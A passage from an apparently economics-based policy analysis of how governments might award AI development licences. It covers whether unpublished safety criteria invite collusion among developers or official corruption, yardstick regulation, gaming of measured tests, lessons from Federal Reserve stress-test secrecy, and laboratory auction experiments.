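| Nothing | 80% | 0% |

If the buyer publishes only the winning price, the rival sees the invitation to collude only when the rival could not supply and the inviter won at the reserve price. If the buyer publishes nothing, a supplier learns that its partner has cheated only when it loses a contract it expected to win. Withholding bids is therefore better at preventing collusion than at breaking up existing collusion. Iossa and colleagues note that public buyers often have to publish the winning price, which rules out publishing nothing (the last row).

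This defence suits AI licences better, because officials can keep the losing offers confidential and still publish the winner's commitments for outsiders to check. But it fails if developers announce their offers themselves.

Iossa and colleagues also briefly discuss a secret reserve price that the buyer draws at random. This comes closest to an unpublished criterion. A supplier that does not know the reserve price cannot bid exactly at it, so it can neither send a clear invitation nor step in safely when its partner cannot supply. The equivalent for a licence is a secret minimum offer, which in the example with two developers would also make it risky to offer nothing. Hiding the pass mark may therefore be useful even where hiding which applicant the government prefers is harmful.

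Collusion is also easier when contracts come up at different times than when they come up together, according to Iossa and colleagues, because a supplier whose rival breaks the agreement can retaliate sooner. The judge in the AT&T-Time Warner merger case had assumed the opposite, reasoning that one firm would have to go first and trust its rival to follow. A government with several licences to award should therefore probably ask for sealed offers for all of them at once.

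A buyer can also deter collusion by lowering its reserve price, the most it will pay, but it then sometimes fails to buy anything. *Coordination in the Fight Against Collusion* (Iossa, Loertscher and colleagues, 2023) finds that a single buyer running two markets will deter collusion in some cases where two separate buyers would not. The cheapest way to deter it is to set a lower reserve price in one market than in the other, and each separate buyer would prefer that the other set the lower one. Two governments that license the same developers could have a similar problem with minimum safety requirements, with each preferring that the other set the stricter ones.

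These measures do little against firms that already collude in most of their business. Salmon regards such firms as a matter for competition law, because they can retaliate outside the auction against a firm that breaks the agreement. The leading AI developers would have many ways to do this, since they also compete for customers, staff and chips.

### When the official sells the criteria

If applicants know the scoring rule before they make their offers, they lose the uncertainty that tacit collusion depends on. But the official who writes the rule may be corrupt. *Fine-tailored for the Cartel* (Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok, 2008) studies what happens when that official takes bribes.

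In the model, two firms compete for a series of public contracts. The government cares about several qualities, and the weight it gives each one varies from contract to contract. Only the official in charge learns the true weights. The official announces a scoring rule, and each firm then submits a sealed offer with a price and a level of each quality. An offer's score is the weighted sum of its qualities minus its price. In this format, called a first-score auction, the offer with the highest score wins if that score is at least zero, and the winner is paid the price it asked for.

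Each firm can produce some qualities cheaply, and only that firm knows which. Before the official announces the scoring rule, each firm can secretly promise a bribe in return for particular weights. A firm pays the bribe only if it wins under a rule it asked for.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is buying an AI system and values testing and protection against theft at 8 per unit each. One developer is good at testing and the other at security. Supplying q units costs a developer 8q² for its strength and 16q² for the other quality. If the scoring weights match the government's values, each developer does best to supply half a unit of its strength and a quarter of a unit of the other quality. This offer is worth 6 to the government and costs the developer 3.

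Now suppose the winner has bribed the official to put all the weight on the winner's stronger quality. Each unit of that quality now scores 16, and the other quality scores nothing. The winner supplies one unit at a cost of 8 and can charge 16 if its rival does not compete.

| | Price the government pays | True worth to the government | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, honest weights | 3 | 6 | 0 |
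| Collusion, honest weights | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Collusion, tailored weights | 16 | 8 | 8, less the bribe |

Collusion alone eliminates the government's gain of 3. If an official is also compliant, the government loses a further 8, because it overpays for a system whose developer neglected half of what the government wanted.

In a single round, however, the firms have trouble using bribes. Suppose one firm promises the official a bribe for a rule that favours testing. A rival that is also good at testing can make a slightly better offer, because it owes no bribe, and win the contract. The official has then risked punishment without being paid. Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok show that an official who minds this enough will refuse any request that comes from only one firm. In the resulting equilibrium, neither firm asks for a favour and the official announces the true weights.

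This protection depends on firms not knowing each other's strengths. If everyone knows one thing that each firm does better than its rival, the firms can safely compete by offering bribes, and the official ends up with all the profit.

When the government awards contracts repeatedly, the firms can solve both problems by taking turns. They fix the order in advance, regardless of costs or what the government wants. The firm whose turn it is promises the official a bribe just large enough to cover his expected punishment, and asks him to put all the weight on a criterion it can meet cheaply. The other firm promises no bribe and submits an offer that will lose. If a firm ever wins out of turn, both know that someone has cheated, and they compete from then on.

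This simple arrangement works better with a corrupt official, who changes the contract to suit the firm whose turn it is. If the official were honest, that firm might be badly suited to the contract. The arrangement requires only that each firm is good at something, which is probably true of the leading AI developers.

The firms also have to care enough about future contracts. With the costs in the example, and if the official expects no punishment, the condition that Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok derive holds when a profit in the next round is worth at least 78% of the same profit now. If the official expects a punishment equivalent to losing 2, the figure rises to 88%. If the expected punishment is 4 or more, the condition cannot hold. A credible threat of punishment can therefore help prevent collusion, but Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok point out that favouritism is hard to prove because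 any set of criteria favours someone.

The official's punishment may also increase with how far the official bends the rule, so a small distortion requires a smaller bribe than a large one. The firms can then save on bribes by letting the winner vary with the government's true preferences. But a losing firm cannot tell whether those preferences suited its rival or the rival paid a bigger bribe than they had agreed. As a result, the firms sometimes punish each other when nobody has cheated, and the unpredictable award again costs the ring money.

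Governments often move officials between posts to prevent corruption. Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok conclude that rotation is likely to make collusion more profitable for firms. In their model, each official handles one contract and accepts a bribe that only covers the risk of taking it, so the firms keep the rest of the profit. They infer the effect of rotation from this result and do not model a long-serving official for comparison. Such an official might take a larger share of the profit. That would make collusion less attractive to the firms but would not by itself get the government a better contract.

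Every applicant in this model knows the criteria and their weights before making an offer, so publishing them does not by itself prevent favouritism. A rule bent to favour one applicant may even look like an ordinary technical requirement. Lambert Mogiliansky and Kosenok cite an African country that asked for telephone equipment able to survive freezing climates, which only one company, from Scandinavia, could supply.

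They recommend making officials justify their criteria in writing and consulting the firms anonymously before the contest, because a firm can often recognise a rule written to favour its rival. This seems sensible for AI, where few people outside the developers could tell whether an unusual testing requirement was reasonable. But when the firms are taking turns to win, the losing firm has no reason to complain, so officials would also need to consult outside researchers or smaller developers.

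Burguet and Che's *Competitive Procurement with Corruption* (2004) also deals with an official who abuses discretion over the selection rule, but without a cartel. Firms can capture that discretion without colluding with each other, so breaking up a ring would not be enough to prevent its abuse.

*Corruption and Competition in Procurement* (2005), by Compte, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Verdier, models an official who sells a firm an illegal chance to resubmit its offer. This can sustain collusion even over a single contract, because a firm that breaks the agreement by making a better offer must expect its rival to buy the chance to beat it. Sealed offers therefore protect the government only if officials keep them sealed.

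*Collusive Market-Sharing and Corruption in Procurement* (Lambert-Mogiliansky and Sonin, 2006) studies an official with the legal right to let all firms revise their offers at the same time. When there are several contracts to award, a corrupt official can use this right to help the firms divide them up. Officials who award AI licences might well want the same right, since asking every applicant to improve its safety plan seems like a way to increase safety.

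### When rivals set the standard

A government that does not know how safe a model can reasonably be may set its standard by comparing developers. This is a form of yardstick regulation, which Andrei Shleifer set out in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). Shleifer considered a regulator that sets prices for local monopolies without knowing how far each could cut its costs. If the regulator bases a company's price on that company's own costs, it lowers the price whenever the company cuts its costs, so the company has little reason to cut them. Shleifer proposed basing each company's price on the average cost of similar companies elsewhere, so that a company that cuts its costs keeps the saving.

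The same reasoning applies to threshold approval, with safety in place of cost. If the regulator raises a developer's pass mark whenever that developer does well, the developer has a reason to hide what it can do. If the pass mark depends only on the other developers' results, no developer can lower its own mark by doing badly, but they can lower each other's marks if they all agree to perform below their ability.

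Suppose two developers can each show up to 10 points of safety, at a cost of 5 per point. The regulator approves any developer that shows at least as much safety as the other. Approval is worth 60 to each developer if both get it, and 100 to a developer that gets it alone. If both show 2 points, both pass and each nets 50. But if one shows 3, the other fails, and the first nets 85. Each therefore tries to stay ahead until both show 10 points, and each then nets only 10.

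If both developers agree to show 2 points, each gains 40 compared with competing, and the public loses 8 points of safety from each. The regulator would see two developers that both met the standard, with no sign that either could do five times as much. As in the contests for a limited number of places, each developer is tempted to break the agreement, so it needs a threat of retaliation, such as tougher competition over the next model.

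The developers might not even need a threat. Suppose approval is worth 60 to a developer whether or not its rival gets it. If both show 2 points, a developer that shows 3 pays 5 more and gains nothing. It is then an equilibrium for both to show 2 points, or any other matching number. Developers who expect little from each other can therefore stay at a low standard without any agreement.

If the pass mark is instead fixed at 6, each developer shows 6 points and nets 30 whatever the other does, so the two would gain nothing from an agreement.

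Collusion of this kind works only if almost every developer takes part, since one developer that shows 9 points reveals what is possible. That may not be hard to arrange when there are only a few leading developers. A developer can also hold back simply by not reporting a good test result. Experimenters have tested yardstick rules in the laboratory. The European Commission has fined German car makers for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

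Keeping the comparison method secret would probably not help much, because weaker results from every developer will lower both the average and the best result, whichever the regulator uses. The regulator needs information that the colluding developers do not control, such as tests by its own evaluators or results from developers outside the group. It can also combine the comparison with a fixed minimum, as Bornstein and colleagues do when they reward the more compliant of two models that have already passed a threshold. Developers who collude can then avoid only the safety work above the minimum.

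## What unpublished safety criteria do to developers' effort

Keeping the criteria secret also affects a developer that has nobody to collude with. Supporters of secrecy argue that developers who know what officials will check will prepare for that and neglect everything else. Critics reply that developers can't prepare for a check they know nothing about. Either side can be right, depending mostly on how much approval is worth compared with the cost of the safety work.

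### Effort goes where the reward is

The case for secrecy starts from the multitask problem, which Holmstrom and Milgrom set out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. If putting more effort into one task makes the others harder, a bigger reward for that task draws effort away from the rest. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) explain in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that an employer who wants some effort on the hard-to-measure tasks may therefore have to offer weak rewards for all of them.

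A safety team also has limited hours. Suppose a regulator can score how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but not how well the developer protects the model from theft. If refusals earn a large reward, the developer may move engineers from security to refusals, and could become less safe while its score rises. This is gaming, which means improving what officials measure without improving what the measure is meant to track.

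Ederer and colleagues give the example of American law schools. The magazine U.S. News ranks them by a published formula, which once gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' jobs and 15% to faculty resources. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 U.S. News signalled that it would stop disclosing every detail of its method.

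Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which part of the syllabus the examiners would choose, so that they would have to learn all of it.

### Announced and unannounced tests

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares testing with catching speeding drivers. Suppose the police can watch only one of ten stretches of road, and the fine is 100. If they announce which stretch, everyone slows down there and speeds on the other nine. If they don't, the expected fine is 10 on every stretch. A driver who gains 8 per stretch from speeding slows down everywhere, but one who gains 15 speeds everywhere, including on the stretch where an announcement would have worked. (The numbers are invented.)

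So the police should announce the location if most drivers are hard to deter. Lazear likewise concludes that teachers should tell students who find learning hard exactly what the test requires.

The same reasoning also applies to safety approval. Suppose approval is worth V to a developer, and bringing each of two safety areas up to standard costs 5. Officials have time to test only one area. If they announce which one, the developer spends 5 on that area whenever V is above 5, and nothing on the other.

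Now suppose officials are equally likely to test either area. Covering one area earns the developer V/2 − 5 on average, and covering both earns V − 10 for certain. The second area costs 5 and adds V/2, so it is worth covering only when V is above 10. Below 10, covering one area also loses money on average, so the developer does nothing.

| Value of approval | Officials announce one area and test it | Officials test either area with equal chance | Officials announce both areas and test both |
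|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Spends 0 | Spends 0 | Spends 0 |
| Between 5 and 10 | Spends 5 | Spends 0 | Spends 0 |
| Above 10 | Spends 5 | Spends 10 | Spends 10 |

Keeping the criteria secret doubles the developer's effort when the prize is large and eliminates it when the prize is small. Secrecy never does better than testing both areas openly, so its only advantage here is that it halves the work for officials, which may still matter because skilled evaluators are scarce.

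Officials usually don't know V. If it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, the developer spends 2.9 on average when they announce the area and 1.7 when they don't. If the range is 0 to 30, it spends 4.2 on average when they announce the area and 6.7 when they don't. The developer spends more on average under secrecy once the top of the range is above 15.

The prize has to be larger when more areas might come up. With ten possible areas, the developer covers all ten if V is above 50 and otherwise covers none. The prize also has to be larger if officials might reject the application however well the developer prepares. If the chance of that is 40%, the developer in the two-area example needs V to be above 16.7 instead of 10.

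A hidden pass mark works in much the same way. Suppose there is one area, each point of safety costs 1, and the pass mark is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Each extra point raises the chance of approval by 10 percentage points, so the developer provides 10 points if V is above 10 and none if V is below 10. If the government published a pass mark of 5, any developer with V above 5 would provide 5 points.

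The right to release a leading model is probably worth many times what the safety work costs, which favours keeping the test unannounced. A somewhat faster review or a small grant of computing time is worth much less, and developers could ignore it if the test is secret. Secrecy could also lead smaller developers to ignore approval, which may be worth little more to them than it costs to obtain.

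In all these examples, the developer knows the full list of areas but not which one officials will check. If it did not know the list, no amount of spending could give it certainty, and it might spend money on things officials do not value.

### When hiding the weights reduces gaming

Approval in the two-area example is all or nothing, whereas Ederer and colleagues study a reward that rises steadily with performance. In their model, an agent works on two tasks, and only the agent knows which is easier for it. The person who sets the reward wants reasonable effort on both.

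When the weights are published, the agent concentrates on the task it finds easier. Ederer and colleagues show that no published linear scheme can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks, even if the agent can choose from a menu of schemes. They then consider a scheme with hidden weights, in which the person setting the reward commits to choosing at random between two formulas, one mainly rewarding the first task and the other mainly the second. An agent that dislikes risk then works on both tasks, so that it earns something under either formula.

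Suppose a developer has a safety budget of 20. Each point of security costs it 4, and each point of misuse prevention costs it 5. If its reward is the average of its two scores, it spends the whole budget on security, scores 5 there and 0 on misuse prevention, and receives a reward of 2.5.

If officials instead reward only one area, chosen by a coin toss, a developer that cares only about its average reward behaves as before. But a cautious developer, here meaning one that values every doubling of its reward equally, splits the money evenly and scores 2.5 on security and 2 on misuse. Secrecy balances its effort, but also makes its reward uncertain and lowers the average from 2.5 to 2.25.

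An employer has to pay a worker extra to accept that uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme does better than any hidden one in each of three cases:

- the agent has no private knowledge about which task is cheaper for it;
- it does not mind risk enough for the uncertainty to make it work on both tasks;
- whoever sets the reward does not care enough about balance.

Hidden weights do better when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when it strongly dislikes risk and officials can measure performance accurately.

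AI developers clearly know more than officials about which safety work is easiest for them. Balance across different kinds of safety work also matters, since a model that refuses every dangerous request is still dangerous if anyone can steal it. It is less clear that developers dislike risk. A company with wealthy investors and several models in preparation may not worry much about one rejection. Measurement is probably the weakest point, because safety tests are still crude. When scores are noisy, hidden weights that depend mainly on one score expose the developer to more of that noise than a published average would.

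Officials in a beauty contest usually look at the applications before deciding how much each criterion matters, and seldom choose the weights at random. Ederer and colleagues find that this discretion encourages an agent to balance its effort in much the same way as random weights do, because the agent is just as unsure of the weights when it does the work.

### Secret models in bank stress tests

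Banking provides the most direct experience of this problem. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. The results affect how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. For years the Fed kept most details of its models secret. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that banks with full knowledge of the models would take the risks that the models measured badly.

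Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse a bank's choice between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank passes the stress test if it chooses the safe asset, or if the regulator's estimate for the risky one is above a publicly known pass mark. Leitner and Williams ask whether the regulator should show the bank this estimate before the bank chooses.

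If the regulator discloses the estimate, the bank takes the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough, even if it knows the estimate is wrong. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to rely on what it knows about the asset. It avoids bad assets for fear of failing, but it may avoid some good ones too.

In one of their examples, the safe asset always pays $1. The risky asset pays $2 in normal times and some amount ω, between $0 and $1, in a crisis. A bank that is short of cash in a crisis also harms others. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 20% and the harm is $3.50. On average, the bank gains 0.6 + 0.2ω by choosing the risky asset over the safe one, which is always positive. Society gains 0.2ω − 0.1, which is positive only if ω is above 0.5.

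Write u for the bank's gain from passing with the risky asset and c for its cost of failing. The bank takes the risky asset when its chance of passing is above

c / (c + u).

Suppose c is 2.1. A bank with ω at 0.5 has u = 0.7, so it needs a 75% chance of passing to choose the risky asset. If the pass mark is also 0.5 and the regulator's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, this bank has a 50% chance of passing. It chooses the safe asset, and so do some banks with slightly better risky assets that society would want them to hold. The regulator can correct this by lowering the pass mark until a bank at 0.5 passes 75% of the time. A bank then takes the risky asset only when society would want it to.

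Leitner and Williams find that a regulator who can set the pass mark does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure. With secrecy, an easy test is enough because the bank uses its own knowledge to screen out bad assets.

The result weakens if the bank loses little by failing. If c is only 0.1, the bank at 0.5 takes the risky asset whenever its chance of passing exceeds 12.5%. A test hard enough to keep out worse assets would also fail most good ones near that level. The regulator may then do better to reveal something, such as whether its estimate is above or below a certain cutoff, so that a bank does not try when the estimate is low. The published version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) lists a high appetite for risk among the conditions that can make some disclosure best.

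In the AI case, the full release of a new model corresponds to the risky asset, and a limited release to the safe one. The developer probably knows more than the evaluators about what the model can do. If failing the review delays the developer by only a few weeks, it will submit almost anything, whether or not it knows the test. Secrecy would work better if a developer that failed had to wait a long time before applying again.

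Leitner and Williams also consider a regulator that must use one pass mark for very different banks. No single mark is both easy enough for the cautious banks and hard enough for the bold ones, and if the banks differ enough, full transparency is better than full secrecy. This may well apply to AI, where a regulator could face both a company that can absorb a failed review and a start-up that cannot.

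Partial disclosure might also leave developers vulnerable to the same failures. Leitner and Williams warn that if the Fed shows how its models treat sample loan portfolios, banks may end up holding similar assets. Developers who study the same sample evaluations might likewise adopt the same safety measures.

### The Federal Reserve gives up secrecy

Until 2018 the Fed published only a broad description of its stress-test models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a blog post about Leitner and Williams's work. From 2019 it added some equations and key variables. Banks still complained that they could fail unexpectedly after preparing carefully, and banking groups sued the Fed. The Fed then agreed to disclose the models fully, as *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn* reported.

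The proposal that followed, the Federal Reserve Board's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), would have the Fed publish complete documentation of the models every year and invite comments on any important change. The Board argued that banks could plan better, and perhaps lend more, if they knew how much capital each line of business would require. The same worry about lost investment appears in Leitner and Williams's model. They cite some evidence for it, a study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino suggesting that uncertainty over mortgage rules led banks to lend less. However, American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reported concern that banks would use the information to lower their capital requirements.

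In February 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) froze capital requirements based on the stress test until 2027 so that it could first correct its models in response to comments. It adopted the reforms on 30 September by six votes to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reported that the final rules are largely the same as the proposals. Governor Michael Barr voted against them and said that they would significantly weaken the test.

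The Fed's decision does not settle the economic argument, because the Fed weighed fairness and accountability as well as incentives. The 32 banks in the 2026 test also range from American Express to Goldman Sachs, and Leitner and Williams favour transparency when banks are that varied. But the episode suggests that secrecy can be hard to maintain when the firms under review have the money and the motive to sue, as AI developers would.

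### When applicants work out the rule

Applicants may also gradually work out some of the unpublished criteria without a lawsuit. Strategic classification, a field of computer science, studies decision rules that people try to satisfy by changing what the rules measure, as when borrowers alter their finances to get a loan. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues consider applicants who cannot see the rule and try to infer it from earlier decisions. An institution that expects gaming can allow for it when designing the rule, but this is harder if applicants act on mistaken guesses. Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting extra errors the "price of opacity", and they identify conditions under which the institution would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

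In the two-area example, the extra effort that secrecy produces disappears as developers learn which area is tested, even if the regulator publishes nothing. Suppose the regulator always tests the same area and keeps it secret, but developers begin to suspect from past winners that the area is security. If a developer thinks the chance of this is q, covering the other area as well is worth its cost of 5 only if (1 − q)V is above 5. V therefore has to be above 10 when q is 50%, above 20 when q is 75%, and above 50 when q is 90%.

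A regulator can prevent this by choosing the area to test afresh each time, so that developers can't learn anything about the next test from past awards. But it can do this only with what it checks. If officials care more about security than about misuse, every award gives developers some evidence of that preference.

Some applicants will also learn the hidden criteria sooner than others. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2022), Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues study groups of applicants who each learn about a hidden rule from their own acquaintances. They find that a rule meant to raise overall quality can lower the true quality of some groups. An AI developer might learn about a secret test by helping to design it, hiring a former evaluator or having applied before. In the two-area example, such a developer can get approval by spending 5, while a newcomer has to spend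 10 to be sure of it. If approval is worth between 5 and 10, only the insider applies, and it neglects the area it knows officials will not test.

### Adding rivals

In the research discussed so far, one applicant's success does not reduce another's chances. Holmstrom and Milgrom, Ederer and colleagues, and Leitner and Williams each analyse a single agent or bank, while Lazear's drivers and the applicants in strategic classification do not compete for a limited number of places. These results therefore fit threshold approval better than a rationed award.

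Suppose two developers want a single licence worth V. Officials toss a coin to choose one of two areas, test both developers in it, and toss again to pick the winner if both pass. If each developer covers both areas, each has an even chance of winning and expects to gain V/2 − 10, so V has to be above 20, not 10, for that gain to be positive.

When V is between 10 and 20, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, one developer covers both areas and the other stays away. In the second, each developer covers a different area and hopes officials test that one, so the licence always goes to a developer that has neglected half of the safety work. The two developers together spend 10, the same as if officials had announced the area. An insider does especially well in this range because it spends 5 on the area it knows officials will test, and a rival without that knowledge does best to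 stay away.

Bornstein and colleagues also assume rival developers, but their regulator publishes a threshold and gives a premium to the more compliant AI model in each pair. It measures compliance as a single number, as in the rule that an N95 respirator must filter out at least 95% of airborne particles. A developer applies only if approval and the premium together are worth more to it than the cost of reaching the threshold. It knows that cost in advance, so it never gives up because the standard is unclear.

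But a multitask problem can remain when a regulator combines several measures into a single score. Bornstein and colleagues suggest that the regulator could weight the measures and add them up. If the score were the average of the two areas and the threshold were half of full marks, a developer could pass by perfecting one area and ignoring the other. If the score were the lower of the two, the developer would have to work on both. A published threshold therefore needs a formula that does not let strength in one area make up for neglect in another.

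Hiding the area that decides the premium would have a different effect from hiding the area that decides approval. Suppose two developers have passed the threshold and compete for a premium. Each privately values it at v, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Each further point of safety costs 1, and neither developer gets its spending back. If officials announce the area in advance, a developer in equilibrium spends v²/20 on it, which is 5 for a developer that values the premium at 10. If officials instead choose between two areas by a coin toss after the developers have spent, that developer spends v²/40 on each area, or 2.5 on each. In this example, secrecy spreads the same total effort over both areas, provided that the rivals compete rather than hold back together because they are unsure what officials want.

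A regulator can also publish the criteria and keep only the test questions secret. Bornstein and colleagues' scheme allows this because the regulator tests on its own data, so a developer cannot pass by training the model on the answers. If the published areas and the formula cover what officials care about, preparing for such a test is much the same as making the model safer.

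## Laboratory experiments

Economists have paid people to play suppliers in experiments that test whether rivals hold back when they are unsure what a buyer wants. None of these experiments involves AI or safety, but some recreate the theory's conditions closely enough to test its predictions.

### Holding back when the favourite is secret

Fugger and colleagues ran their model as a game with 372 participants at a university in the European Union. Participants played suppliers in 28 auctions, the first three for practice, and received their profits in cash. The bidding was open, as in the model, and each supplier had a cost between 0 and 100 that only it knew.

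A computer played the buyer. In the discretionary contests, it had a hidden preference of 10 or 30 for one bidder. Price-only auctions served as a comparison.

The discretionary contests had two or four suppliers and a reserve price of 100 or 150. The higher reserve price let suppliers bid well above their highest possible cost. In all six versions, the model predicts that suppliers can avoid competing altogether, in which case the buyer pays the reserve price.

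| Suppliers | Hidden preference | Reserve price | Buyer's cost under discretion | Buyer's cost in a price-only auction | Contests ending in collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 74.05 | 68.52 | 45% |
| 2 | 30 | 100 | 89.30 | 78.52 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 150 | 126.85 | 68.52 | 74% |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 71.49 | 57.34 | 33% |
| 4 | 10 | 150 | 56.38 | 42.34 | 10% |
| 4 | 30 | 150 | 100.63 | 57.34 | 40% |

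The buyer's cost is the price plus the average extra cost of using a supplier other than the favourite. A contest counts as collusive if bidding stopped while every supplier still had a chance of winning and every bid was above the bidder's own cost.

Discretion raised the buyer's costs in all six versions, by 8% to 85%. The statistical evidence is weakest for the version with four suppliers and a hidden preference of 10. The buyer always paid less than the model predicts, because many contests did not end in collusion, and prices were below the reserve price even in those that did.

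The contest with two suppliers, a hidden preference of 30 and a reserve price of 100 has the same structure as the earlier example of two developers and one licence. In that example, the government's theoretical average benefit was 0 under discretion and 18.3 under a price-only auction. The equivalent figures from the laboratory results are about 11 and 21. Discretion therefore did better than the theory predicts, but it would still give the government only about half the benefit of the auction.

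### What weakened collusion

The buyer's cost was lower with four suppliers than with two, although the model predicts no difference. With a hidden preference of 10 and a reserve price of 150, the cost fell from 126.85 with two suppliers to 56.38 with four. With a hidden preference of 30 and a reserve price of 100, it fell from 89.30 to 71.49.

Lowering the reserve price from 150 to 100 saved the buyer about 53 with two suppliers, close to the 50 it would have saved under full collusion. With four suppliers it saved only 29, because competition had already brought many prices well below 150.

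Reducing the hidden preference from 30 to 10 saved the buyer about 15 with two suppliers and 44 with four. Part of this saving is automatic, because a buyer with a weaker preference loses less when it gets the wrong supplier. But the lowest bids also fell, by about 15 and 37 respectively, so the suppliers were competing harder. One likely reason, as in the earlier licence example, is that a failed attempt to undercut costs a supplier less when the hidden preference is small. With two suppliers, it costs about 5 in expected profit when the hidden preference is 10 and about 15 when it is 30.

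The 10% figure makes the contests with four suppliers look more competitive than they were. Fugger and colleagues also counted partial collusion, in which at least two suppliers stopped above their costs while they still had a chance of winning. This happened in 66% to 87% of the four-supplier contests. In those contests the lowest bid averaged between 35 and 74 above the lowest cost, whereas the gap in a competitive auction would average about 20. A government that attracts four developers instead of two can expect better offers, but some developers may still offer less than they could.

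As participants played more auctions, a high reserve price and a large hidden preference each tended to raise the buyer's cost, while more suppliers tended to lower it. The computer regrouped participants at random before each auction, which made it hard to punish a particular rival later. The leading AI developers would meet the same few rivals repeatedly, so they might hold back more than these participants did.

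Fugger and colleagues did not test an auction in which the buyer published its preference. They only calculated what such an auction would cost, and the results were within 4 points of the predicted cost of a price-only auction. Their case for publishing a scoring rule is therefore based on theory and on the effect of a smaller hidden preference.

### Sealed offers and what suppliers know about rivals

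Haruvy and Katok compared open bidding with sealed offers among 128 participants at an American university. Each took part in 40 auctions with four suppliers. The computer gave each supplier a fixed quality between its cost and its cost plus 300. The buyer chose the supplier with the highest quality minus price. Everyone knew this rule and their own quality. In half of the auctions they also knew their rivals' quality.

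The table gives the buyer's average benefit, which is the winner's quality minus its price.

| | Open bidding | Sealed offers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers know rivals' quality | 186.1 | 206.0 |
| Suppliers do not know rivals' quality | 211.9 | 224.7 |

The buyer did better with sealed offers in both rows and with rivals' quality hidden in both columns. Theory predicts that the buyer gets about 183 from both open bidding with known quality and sealed offers with hidden quality. The sealed offers did better because participants bid lower than they needed to. In theory, a supplier whose quality exceeds its cost by 100 should add 25 to its cost in a sealed offer, but each extra 100 of this advantage raised actual bids by only about 7.

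In open bidding with known quality, a supplier could work out who was ahead and improve its offer by just enough to take the lead. When it did not know its rivals' quality, it could still see their prices but could not tell whether it was winning. The same kind of uncertainty led suppliers to hold back in the experiment by Fugger and colleagues, but here they bid harder. Most often, a supplier made only one bid in the auction.

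The difference probably comes from what suppliers knew about their own chances. In the contests with a secret favourite, every supplier had the same chance of being preferred, and the reserve price was an obvious price to stop at. In Haruvy and Katok's contests, a supplier with low quality knew it was probably behind, so it could not count on an even chance at a high price. Those contests also had no reserve price. Haruvy and Katok suggest that suppliers might stay at the reserve price if they thought the buyer's choice was essentially random.

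Uncertainty about rivals may therefore make AI developers compete harder for licences if they have a fair idea of how officials rate them. Developers with no idea of their own rating have more reason to hold back.

Discretion can also do better than a price-only auction when offers are sealed. Fugger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it did so once there were enough suppliers, although each supplier knew how the buyer valued its quality.

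In a more recent experiment, described in *Licensed to Deal*, Dillon and Tomaselli (2025) sold real firms business licences for new markets in a low-income country. Mean bids were 61% lower in open auctions than in sealed ones. Collusion may explain the difference, but firms that can see each other's bids also learn what others think a licence is worth, and Dillon and Tomaselli consider that the lower valuations may have been more accurate. Even so, the result gives governments another reason to be cautious about letting applicants see each other's offers.

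### Telling sellers what their projects are worth

Governments that pay landholders to protect the environment have to decide whether to tell them how much each project would help. Cason, Gangadharan and Duke (2002), in *A Laboratory Study of Auctions for Reducing Non-Point Source Pollution*, tested this with students in Australia and the United States. (A journal published the study in 2003.)

Each of the 11 sessions had eight sellers, who could each offer two or three projects to reduce the nitrogen running off their land. The buyer had a fixed budget and chose the projects with the lowest price per unit of pollution prevented, taking at most one from each seller and paying the asking price. Usually four or five of the eight sellers sold a project. In six sessions, sellers knew how much pollution each of their projects would prevent, while in the other five they knew only their costs.

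Sellers submitted sealed offers over several rounds. After each round, they learned only which of their own offers the buyer would accept if the auction ended then, and they could change their prices. The auction ended when the list of successful sellers stopped changing or after a maximum number of rounds that the sellers did not know.

At first it made little difference whether sellers knew the value of their projects, but as sellers gained experience, the auctions in which they knew it prevented less pollution than those in which they didn't. Cason and colleagues measured the pollution prevented as a percentage of the most that the budget could have prevented. They estimate that this percentage was heading towards a level about 11 percentage points lower when sellers knew the value. Over the first five periods, the average difference was about 6 points and was not statistically significant.

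The loss came from the best projects. As an invented example, suppose the buyer pays about 30 per unit of pollution prevented. A seller whose project costs 5,000 and prevents 300 units could ask for almost 9,000 and still be accepted. A seller who does not know the project is this good would ask for closer to 5,000. In the experiment, sellers who knew the value of their projects asked for about 1,600 more for a high-quality project than for a low-quality one with the same cost. Some asked for too much, and the buyer rejected projects it should have funded.

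Between auctions, the sellers could talk to each other freely for up to two minutes. Only one of the 11 groups managed to collude, and its typical prices in the later periods were between 3 and 14 times cost. The sellers in that group did not know the value of their projects, but one case is not enough to tell whether this made collusion easier. In the other ten groups, the typical markup was usually below 9%. Groups of eight people who had just met therefore seldom formed a bidding ring, even when they were allowed to talk. A few companies that know each other well may find it easier to collude.

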